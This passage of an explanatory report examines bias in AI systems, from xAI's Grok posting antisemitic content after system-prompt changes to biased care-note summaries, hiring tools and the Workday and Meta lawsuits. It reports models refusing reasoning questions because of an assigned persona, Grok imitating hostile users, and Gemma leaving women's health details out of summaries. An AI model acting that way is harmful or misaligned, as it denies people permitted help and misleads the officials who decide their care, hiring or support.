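This is good evidence that a few sentences can change a model's answers on many subjects. It is weaker evidence about the antisemitic posts, because the questions were about politics and did not come from users trying to provoke the bot. The prompts' effect was also limited, since Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The newspaper found that xAI restored Grok's permission to be "politically incorrect" on July 15, a week after the worst posts.

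### Doubts about xAI's explanation

The clearest problem with xAI's explanation is the dates. Grok blamed Jewish executives for the content of films on July 5, more than two days before the update that xAI held responsible. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* notes that Gizmodo was already reporting on the bot's strange behaviour that Sunday. The exchange also appears to predate the two new lines in the published prompt. Neither change can account for it, so the upgrade Musk announced on July 4 may have had some effect of its own. The update may still explain why the posts became so much worse on July 8.

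Outsiders also could not check xAI's account. Willison had first suspected the two published lines, and he later pointed out that the wording xAI blamed was not in the history of its published prompts. The company had started publishing those prompts after the South African episode so that the public could examine them. In its statement, xAI cited "multiple ablations and experiments" but gave no results, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line.

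A broader objection is that the prompt alone should not have been enough to cause the posts. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to a system prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the prompt triggered the posts, he wrote, that would suggest xAI was less strict about safety than its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that the published line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also trained the model further. He wrote this before xAI named the other instructions, so his argument does not directly address them.

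The strongest point in xAI's favour is that the problem seems to have been confined to the public bot. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz had seen only reports of normal behaviour from the private version of Grok. If both versions used the same model, which nobody outside xAI has confirmed, the difference must have come from the instructions, posts or search results that the public bot received.

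Screenshots cannot show how common the posts were. Mowshowitz accepts that users selected and partly engineered the examples in circulation, and that a post to Grok can contain instructions that are not visible in a screenshot. But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. Most plausibly, the retired instructions made Grok imitate hostile users, and its training did too little to prevent this.

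### Personas that lower accuracy

The Grok incident was an accident in which many things changed at once, so its causes are hard to separate. A controlled experiment on a different kind of instruction gives firmer evidence that a line irrelevant to the task can change a model's answers. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), Gupta and colleagues told models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a disabled person, and then gave them reasoning questions that had nothing to do with that identity. They tested four models with 19 personas on 24 sets of questions.

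Accuracy fell for many personas, and the researchers describe the drop as severe for some groups. A disability does not change the answer to a reasoning question, so the drop suggests that the model made assumptions about what a disabled person could know or do.

The bias took two forms. Sometimes the model declined to answer because of the persona, which a reader could notice. In other cases it answered normally but was wrong more often, which only a comparison of scores could reveal. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model might get 70 right without a persona and 55 with one. If ten of the 15 lost points came from refusals, a reader could see those refusals in the transcript, but the other five would look like ordinary mistakes.

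The milder explanation, that a model playing a role imitates an ordinary person who would get some of the questions wrong, cannot fully explain the bias. Every persona involves imitation, yet the size of the bias varied between personas. It also varied between models and sets of questions, so the result does not give a single figure for how much a persona lowers accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding instructions to the prompt, but found that simple ones were not enough. The fairness-trained expert role in the salary study by Keita and colleagues was similarly unreliable. The models in the persona study date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

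### Defence contracts and decisions about people

On July 14, 2025, six days after the worst posts, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2025) announced contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI's products also became available for the government to buy. All four contracts had the same ceiling, so xAI's award is not evidence that the department had judged Grok safer than its rivals or had examined the incident.

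Dawn's *Musk's Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals* (2026) describes a June 2026 court brief in which the Pentagon's AI chief testified that the military was using Grok in Project Maven, its AI-assisted targeting programme, which informs life-and-death decisions. The government filed the brief to defend an xAI data centre's power supply against an environmental lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress how much it needed Grok. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that Maven's AI tools flag areas of interest for human analysts and do not select targets independently.

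The military uses the Grok Gov Model, a version of Grok for federal agencies, and there is no evidence that the July 2025 instructions reached it. The incident is therefore not evidence about the quality of any targeting decision.

The same mechanism could still affect more ordinary decisions. Text about a company's culture changed racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, and an instruction about tone might similarly affect how a model summarises a case file. Suppose a council tells a model to summarise social workers' notes frankly and to reflect their tone. Neutral notes would produce neutral summaries, but if one social worker had written about a family with contempt, the official who decides about the family's support could read that contempt in the summary without the phrases that marked it as one person's opinion.

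An audit using only neutral notes would miss this. The council would have to include hostile notes and compare summaries of the same file with and without the instruction. It would also need to record the complete text that reaches the model, because the approved system prompt may be only part of it. The lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts were missing from the prompts it had published.

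## Summaries and recommendations: effects on the people who read them

A council's summaries of case notes could also differ by gender, even if the model is given no instruction about tone. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using notes about older people who received care from a London local authority. There is good reason to summarise such notes, because one person's records can span decades and overworked staff have missed important details. But a manager who relies on the summary may never learn what it left out.

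### Case notes with the gender swapped

Between 2010 and 2020, social workers wrote a short description of each person's needs. Rickman had Meta's Llama 3 correct the spelling and then write a second version with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman dropped notes that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, and any pair whose sentences did not match in length. That left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, and BART and T5 in 2019.

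Both versions of a note contained the same health terms, so the totals in the summaries should have been about equal:

| Terms about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% to 10% more of these terms for men. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure.

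Gemma also described men's needs more directly. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women. Summaries about women more often described the text instead of the person, or presented a woman as managing "despite" her problems. In one pair, the man's summary reported that he had gone into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's reported a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and a woman with the same notes as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

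Most of the difference came from what Gemma left out. Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the four models had added a diagnosis not in the notes.

The average gap was small: across 3,702 summaries for each gender, Gemma used about 4.1 physical health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women. The test comparing the total numbers of terms overstates the certainty of the result because it treats every word as independent, even though six summaries of the same note have a lot in common. But the differences in individual words passed a second, stricter test, and Rickman found a similar pattern in about 400 invented case notes. The bias is probably real, with little effect on most summaries and a large effect on a few.

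Two automatic measures of sentiment rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, probably because the summaries of men contained more descriptions of illness, which sound negative. Someone who looked only at those scores might have wrongly concluded that Gemma was biased against men rather than women.

### How a softer description could change the care offered

Care depends on need, and managers use records like these to decide how urgently to act. A manager who read the two summaries of the 84-year-old might send an assessor to the man first or approve more hours of help for him. Rickman classes such a difference in care as allocational harm. The study found representational harm that could lead to it, but did not observe any care decisions. A face-to-face assessment should correct some of the first impression, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of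 it.

Direct language could also harm men. A manager who reads that a man is "unable" to meet his needs at home might suggest residential care when he could have stayed at home with support.

A single sentence in a summary can matter more than the average difference between groups. The older BART model ended a woman's summary by saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's summary. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. That difference is too small to be statistically significant, but a social worker could still act on the sentence about the woman's decisions.

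Llama 3's result is unusual in showing no gender bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias found it. Studies that find bias may be easier to publish, so the true share could be lower. Rickman also cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so a model that treats men and women alike in one kind of document may not do so in another. Both 2024 models were small versions, and both now have successors.

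### Minority opinions in public consultations

Governments could also use models to summarize what the public tells them, and the summaries may leave out some ideas. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and then rated how well a summary represented it.

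The researchers trained a small scoring model on these ratings and used it to judge summaries by 18 models. They found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. The order of the opinions also affected the results.

The weakness is in the scoring model. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, which is better than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 but far from close agreement. When people and the scoring model ranked the five original models on representing opinions, the rankings had a correlation of 0.60. With only five models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in six. The loss of minority views is still plausible, and earlier studies that the researchers cite also found it, but its size is uncertain.

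A model can leave a minority view out of a summary without being biased against it. Suppose that 15 of 300 people raise the same objection and the summary has ten sentences. A proportional share would be half a sentence, so the model may well drop the objection. The omission would be a minor flaw in a report of an opinion poll, but it matters more in a consultation, because officials are also looking for arguments they had not considered. American law requires agencies to answer the significant comments on a proposed rule, and a comment can be significant even if only one person makes it.

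Consultations without AI are not very representative either. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined public consultations on AI policy in Australia, which received 510 comments, the United States, which received 326, and Colombia, which received 73. None of the three governments advertised widely or heard from a broad cross-section of the public, and the comments had little influence on policy. If governments reached more people, officials would struggle to read all the replies. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes this difficulty as the basic case for using language models, and cites a proposal to have AI pick out comments that are novel or detailed. A model with that task might preserve an unusual objection better than one that writes a short overview, though the study of 18 models did not test this.

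### Simulated members of a group

Some researchers and companies have let models answer in place of people. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could write the comments that different groups would send about proposed US rules. In the real comments, companies mostly raised costs, law firms questioned the agency's legal authority, and trade unions wrote about safety. No single group covered every concern. The models failed to reproduce this mix. About 60% of their claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's, and claims from personal experience almost disappeared, at 0.8%. The gap in personal experience is hard to close because a model would have to invent the experiences it described.

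Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared models' free-text answers with those of real people. When a model answered as a member of a group, it often sounded like an outsider describing that group. The answers also varied too little. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) cites an early version of this work and gives visually impaired people as an example of a group that the models misrepresented.

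The outsider's tone may come partly from training text that leaves out much of a group's own writing. Kapania and colleagues cite an analysis of a large web collection, which found that the collection's filters were more likely to remove documents associated with Black and Hispanic authors and documents that mentioned sexual orientation.

An invented example shows the lack of variety. If 70% of a group supports a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer for that group will support the policy in every one of 100 simulated interviews. It gets the majority view right but leaves out the 30 people who disagree. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that these faults come from how developers train models and that newer versions are unlikely to remove them. The results from *DOCKET* fit that prediction, though they concern a different task.

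Other researchers are more optimistic. Kapania and colleagues cite work by Argyle and others in which models reproduced human survey results when the prompt included a detailed social background. In their own study, 19 interview researchers repeated an interview from a recent project with a model in place of the participant. At first, the interviewers were surprised by how similar the model's stories were to the participants'. After several more questions, they noticed that its answers lacked depth and context. The interviewers were not neutral judges, because they knew they were talking to a model and had a professional interest in interviewing people, but they could compare its answers with the real transcripts.

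### Stories about sexual and gender minorities

An outsider's view of a group can be sympathetic and still be a stereotype. In August 2024, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 2 how society sees seven groups, and asked 97 people the same questions (*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*). The human respondents' most frequent words for nonbinary people included "confused", "weird" and "brave", while GPT-3.5's included "inclusive" and "courageous". GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 ranked the groups for warmth and competence in much the same order as the respondents did, but rated them all more favourably.

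These answers are weak evidence of bias, because the question was about society's opinion. An answer that society sees bisexual people as confused may accurately describe other people's prejudice.

The stories are more informative, since those prompts only asked for a character from the group. Words about struggle were common in stories about nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters. One nonbinary character felt misunderstood, one lesbian character faced discrimination throughout her life, and villagers condemned one bisexual character as a threat to their morals. Many people do have such experiences, and a writer may want to describe them, but it is a stereotype to assume that hardship is the main thing to tell about such a person. In a simulated consultation on bus fares, a model playing a bisexual passenger might talk about discrimination when a real passenger would complain about the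 price.

Ostrow and Lopez rely on word frequencies and examples from 50 texts per group, so they do not establish what share of stories centred on hardship. They expect newer models to behave similarly but did not test any.

### Reviewers with a biased assistant

A biased summary or recommendation does less damage if the person who reads it can correct it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people in the United States, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés for one of 16 jobs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

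The recommendations came from a simulated tool. In some rounds it favoured one racial group every time. In others it was biased at about the rate that the researchers had measured in three real models that match résumés to job descriptions. After they removed rounds in which a participant had picked the unsuitable candidate, and others affected by an error in the recommendations, 1,526 of 2,300 remained. The table shows how often participants chose both White candidates and only one of the others:

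| How often the tool favoured White candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral recommendations | 49% | 54% |
| Never | 9% | 14% |
| About 25% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| About 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Always | 90% | 85% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. They resisted slightly when it was extreme.

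These percentages describe shortlists, and converting them to each candidate's chance of an interview makes them easier to compare with the earlier audits. If 90% of shortlists contain both White candidates, the average shortlist includes 1.9 of the two White candidates and 1.1 of the two others. A White candidate then has a 95% chance of an interview and another candidate has a 55% chance, a callback gap of 40 percentage points. The largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit was about 3 points, so reviewers who copied one of those models would pass on a much smaller bias. The experiment is most useful as evidence of how closely people follow a tool's preference, whichever group it favours.

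The design probably made people follow the tool more than they otherwise would. With four equally good candidates, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie, and the participant loses nothing by following it. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI less when the task was easy. A recruiter who can see that one candidate is much stronger might ignore the tool more often.

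Participants who distrusted the tool were only partly protected from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the share who favoured White candidates for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 points when the tool recommended only non-White candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when an extreme bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Perhaps they noticed the bias only when it matched a familiar stereotype. These comparisons were exploratory and used small groups, so they need repeating.

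The round without recommendations always came first, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have gone back to choosing evenly after the recommendations stopped.

### Bias that stays in people's own judgement

Glickman and Sharot came closer to testing that in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Their experiments with 1,401 people used an image-recognition network, simple programs and an image generator, but no language model.

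In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on these judgements gave that answer 65% of the time.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If the answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad", the best prediction would be "sad" every time. A network that the researchers trained on such answers did this. When they trained another on almost entirely correct answers with the same 3-point lean, the lean stayed at 3 points. Recruiters' decisions are noisy too, so a tool trained to predict them could turn a slight preference into a strong one.

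A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network for 300 rounds. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their first answer was "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of rounds. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that round, so they could not have been copying it.

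People who worked with other people's answers did not drift this way, partly because those answers were less biased than the network's. Beliefs about the source also mattered, since people who thought the network was another person drifted less, to 55.3% in the last block.

The image experiment is closer to hiring. In each round, 100 participants chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. One group then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. The share of White men among this group's choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%, so the pictures made a difference of about 7 percentage points.

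Participants made the second set of choices after the pictures had gone, so the effect outlasted the pictures. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether it lasted beyond the session. Participants may also have treated the pictures as information about who does the job, which would be sensible if the pictures were representative.

In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. A program overestimated the share by about 25 points, but people's own estimates rose by only about 2 points, or by 5 after longer exposure. They absorbed much less bias than people passed on in the hiring experiment. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but removing a biased tool would probably undo most, though not all, of its influence. People also thought that an accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally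 large.

### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Many employers rely on a person to catch a tool's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 industry survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the same research team argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough, because people cannot adequately identify and correct a tool's bias. Their experiment supports this for fast decisions between similar candidates. The finding also fits the ICO's concern that a tool may in effect make a decision the employer regards as human.

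Earlier studies disagree on whether human reviewers reduce a tool's bias or add to it. Participants in the hiring experiment chose almost evenly between groups when they had no biased advice, but the field experiments with résumés suggest that real employers may not. If so, removing the tool would leave the employers' own bias in place. Wilson and colleagues want to keep people in the process because people are flexible and can be held accountable.

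Summaries are even harder to review than recommendations. A manager who reads Gemma's account of a woman's "health complications" has no reason to suspect that the notes list a chest infection, and never sees how the model would have described a man. The manager would have to open the original notes to find the missing detail, and would need many paired summaries like Rickman's to find that the model describes men and women differently.

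The evidence that training helps is weak. Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how closely a person links racial groups with high or low status. Their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13% higher than that of people who took the test afterwards. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. The overall interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect was also not limited to rounds with biased recommendations, so it does not show that people relied less on the tool. Participants may have inferred from the test that the study was about race.

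Making people more aware of the tool's bias is more promising. Wilson and colleagues cite a study of 260 people by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which people relied less on recommendations when they noticed that the recommendations were biased. Explanations from the tool have had mixed results, and language models' explanations can fail to mention the bias at all, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

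Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the recommendation. Participants in the face experiment did this, and they changed their answer only about a third of the time when the network's answer differed from theirs. This is a useful safeguard for a single decision, but participants' first answers still became more biased over the rounds. An employer who used this method would need to check whether reviewers' initial decisions were drifting towards the tool's.

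Improving the tool can also help its users. In the dot experiment, working with the accurate program cut the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Aylin Caliskan, a researcher on the hiring study, said in the university's account that responsibility should not fall only on the users of these systems, because the scientists who build them know the risks.

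## Lawsuits over automated hiring and layoffs

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, centrally concerns whether companies that build hiring tools share legal responsibility with the employers that use them. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 and was rejected every time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that some rejections arrived within an hour or outside business hours, which suggested that no person had read the applications.

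The case has not reached trial, and nobody has proved that Workday's tools put anyone at a disadvantage. Judge Rita Lin has so far mainly decided which of the alleged conduct would be illegal if the allegations were true.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group, and the plaintiff has to show intent. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group, regardless of intent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what a plaintiff must show for disparate impact: a significant disparity affecting a protected group, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them.

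An employer can still win by justifying the practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under the age discrimination law, the employer only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

In July 2024, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. According to the legal database Midpage's summary of the ruling, knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

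A common first check for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group and treats a result below 0.8 as a sign of a problem. Three invented employers show how it works:

| Employer | Group A advances | Group B advances | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | Fails |
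| Large | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.90 | Passes |
| Large and selective | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 0.75 | Fails |

The small employer fails the rule because of three applicants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large one passes even though 500 fewer people from group B advanced, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. The guidelines address both problems by telling agencies to also consider sample size and statistical significance. The guidelines do not apply to age claims, so the rule has no formal role in the largest part of Mobley's case.

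A tool that advances nearly everyone can easily pass the ratio test. In the callback audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo would have scored about 0.98 by race, even though it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku, which was much stricter, would have scored about 0.79 for men and narrowly failed.

### When a software vendor can be liable

Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday argued that it was none of these. Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. In July she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an agent because employers had allegedly handed over part of their traditional role, including rejecting applicants, to its software.

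She compared this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignore everyone above a cut-off. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet would only be applying the employer's criteria. Workday would be in the same position if its software only applied filters that employers had chosen, but Mobley alleges that the software also makes its own recommendations.

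If discrimination law did not cover software vendors, nobody could be liable for some discriminatory screening. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the court asking both sides in 2024 who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. An employer that did not know about the filter would have no discriminatory intent, and the law would not apply to the vendor.

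Three more plaintiffs later joined the complaint, which was expanded to include claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the California claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the state's law can apply even to applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday would also be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer was liable.

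The same ruling let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a disability claim. She alleges that the software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Lin threw out claims about Asian American applicants and Workday's own hiring, but only because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. In July she refused to let Workday bring an early appeal against a previous ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

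### Workday's defence

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI but not recommended. More than 15,000 people have joined, the most for any of the claims.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It says that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on, and that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever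 scored them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

One of Workday's arguments is that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

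The plaintiffs have not made that comparison either. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation years could stand in for age, as Lin suggested in 2025, but many older applicants leave them out. Law360 reports that Workday can withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects them. Disparity and causation are two of the three things the plaintiffs must prove, so this missing evidence is currently the weakest part of their case.

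Workday told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the claims are false, that customers control their own hiring, and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if the last point is accurate, it mainly answers an accusation of disparate treatment. A tool that isn't given applicants' ages can still disadvantage older people by marking them down for employment gaps or old qualifications.

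Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside firm's analysis, completed in March 2026, which found no evidence of disparate impact in one of the disputed tools. The analysis covered only Workday's own vacancies in the New York City area, and within those the five job profiles with the most applications. The summary's description of the data mentions gender and race but not age. A single audit shows little about settings it didn't test, and Workday itself warns that results may differ elsewhere.

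### Whether the disputed tools are language models

Public documents do not show that a language model judged applicants during most of the period in dispute. The case concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a résumé and a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight grades applicants from A to D, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The 2025 order refers to artificial intelligence and machine learning without identifying the type of model.

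That changed for one tool, Spotlight, in August 2026. Workday (2026) announced in a release note that a large language model would check each required qualification against the résumé and assign the final grade. Only customers who ask for the change get it, and the rest keep the older algorithm. So some current Spotlight grades may come from a language model, but earlier grades did not come from this system. Findings about language models elsewhere in this field are therefore not evidence that Workday's older tools are biased.

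The new grading system could also magnify small errors. Applicants who meet every basic qualification receive an A or B, so missing one apparently means a C or D. Suppose a job has five basic qualifications, and the model correctly recognises each one 97% of the time for men and 95% of the time for women. If the errors are independent, 86% of fully qualified men would get an A or B (0.97⁵), but only 77% of equally qualified women (0.95⁵). The two-point difference in accuracy becomes a gap of more than eight points in grades, yet the ratio of the women's rate to the men's, 0.90, would still pass the four-fifths rule.

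### The Meta layoffs

In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued over layoffs that affected about 8,000 people, or a tenth of the company's workforce. All 26 had taken protected leave and were still employed when they sued. According to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Meta chose people with the help of internal AI systems, keystroke monitoring, performance rankings and dashboards of AI token usage. They also allege that the selection disproportionately affected people on medical, parental or family leave.

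Meta says the claims lack merit and that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". No court has ruled on the dispute.

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, so a token dashboard records how much an employee uses such models. Recording that use is different from having a language model decide whom to dismiss, and the reported allegations do not establish that one did.

The alleged mechanism could disadvantage people who take leave even if the model is unbiased. Suppose two employees each produce 100 units of measured activity for every month they work, and one takes four months of leave. Her yearly total is 800 and her colleague's is 1,200, so a ranking by totals puts her lower even though they worked at the same rate. Dividing each total by the number of months worked would remove the difference. According to the complaint, Meta made no such allowance for leave.

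The suit also avoids some of Workday's objections, because Meta was both the employer and the alleged user of the tools. The plaintiffs still have to show that the scores influenced the selection.

### Why inconsistent models are hard to fit to the law

Disparate treatment requires a discriminatory reason, which is hard to find in a model whose answers vary by chance. If the answer changes when the name on a résumé is changed, the cause may be the name or chance, and the model's own explanation may not show which.

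Disparate impact avoids the question of intent by looking at many decisions together, but it works best when the practice stays the same. Suppose that a tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women in spring and advances 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The vendor then updates the model, and in autumn the tool assesses another 1,000 of each and advances 30% of the men and 40% of the women. In both seasons the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Over the whole year, however, the tool advances 35% of each group and the ratio is 1, even though women fared worse in spring and men fared worse in autumn.

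Such reversals are possible, since older and newer models in the callback audit had different preferences, and the wording of a prompt can also change a gap. Lin partly addressed variation between employers by holding that statistics on a policy's net effect can support a claim even if some employers show no disparity. That helps plaintiffs when most effects go the same way, but opposite effects could still cancel out. Analysing each version of the system separately would avoid this, but the samples would be smaller and the vendor would have to disclose when it made changes.

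A past decision may also be impossible to reproduce. The vendor may have retired the model, and the same model can answer differently on a second run. If the employer kept the exact version of the model, the full prompt and the résumé, an expert could run the case hundreds of times and estimate the applicant's chance of success with and without the details that indicate their group. This would show how much those details reduced the applicant's chances, but not whether the original result was due to bias or chance.

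Part of Lin's reasoning suits such evidence, because applicants who ask the court to stop a practice only have to show that they competed on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. Someone whose chance fell from 60% to 50% because of age would have competed on unequal terms. Compensation is harder to get because it may depend on the individual's qualifications.

### Rules on automated decisions

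The US government's position has changed more than the statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency relied on guidance about AI that later disappeared. In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because an order cannot repeal Title VII, which has expressly included disparate impact since 1991.

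New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio and leaves out age and disability. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

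State rules go further in some respects. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect. California's regulations of October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which should make old decisions easier to examine.

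The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that screen job applicants, influence dismissals or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must check their data for bias, document the system and build in automatic logs. Employers and lenders must have competent people oversee the system and must tell the people affected that it is being used. These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act's current consolidated text gives the date that applies.

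### Arguments over disparate-impact liability

The main argument for disparate-impact liability is that software can exclude a group without anyone intending it. If a commercial tool had the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found in open models, a rejected applicant might find neither a hostile recruiter nor an instruction that mentioned age. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would give that applicant no claim and the vendor little reason to look for the problem.

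Opponents argue that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their numbers by race, which is unfair to individuals. This concern, which appears in the presidential order, is reasonable. A vendor worried about its ratios could adjust a model until it favoured one group, and several models in the callback audit already favoured Black or female names. Unequal outcomes can also have legitimate causes. In Bone and colleagues' study, the training stage that increased the age gap also made the models better at choosing well-matched candidates.

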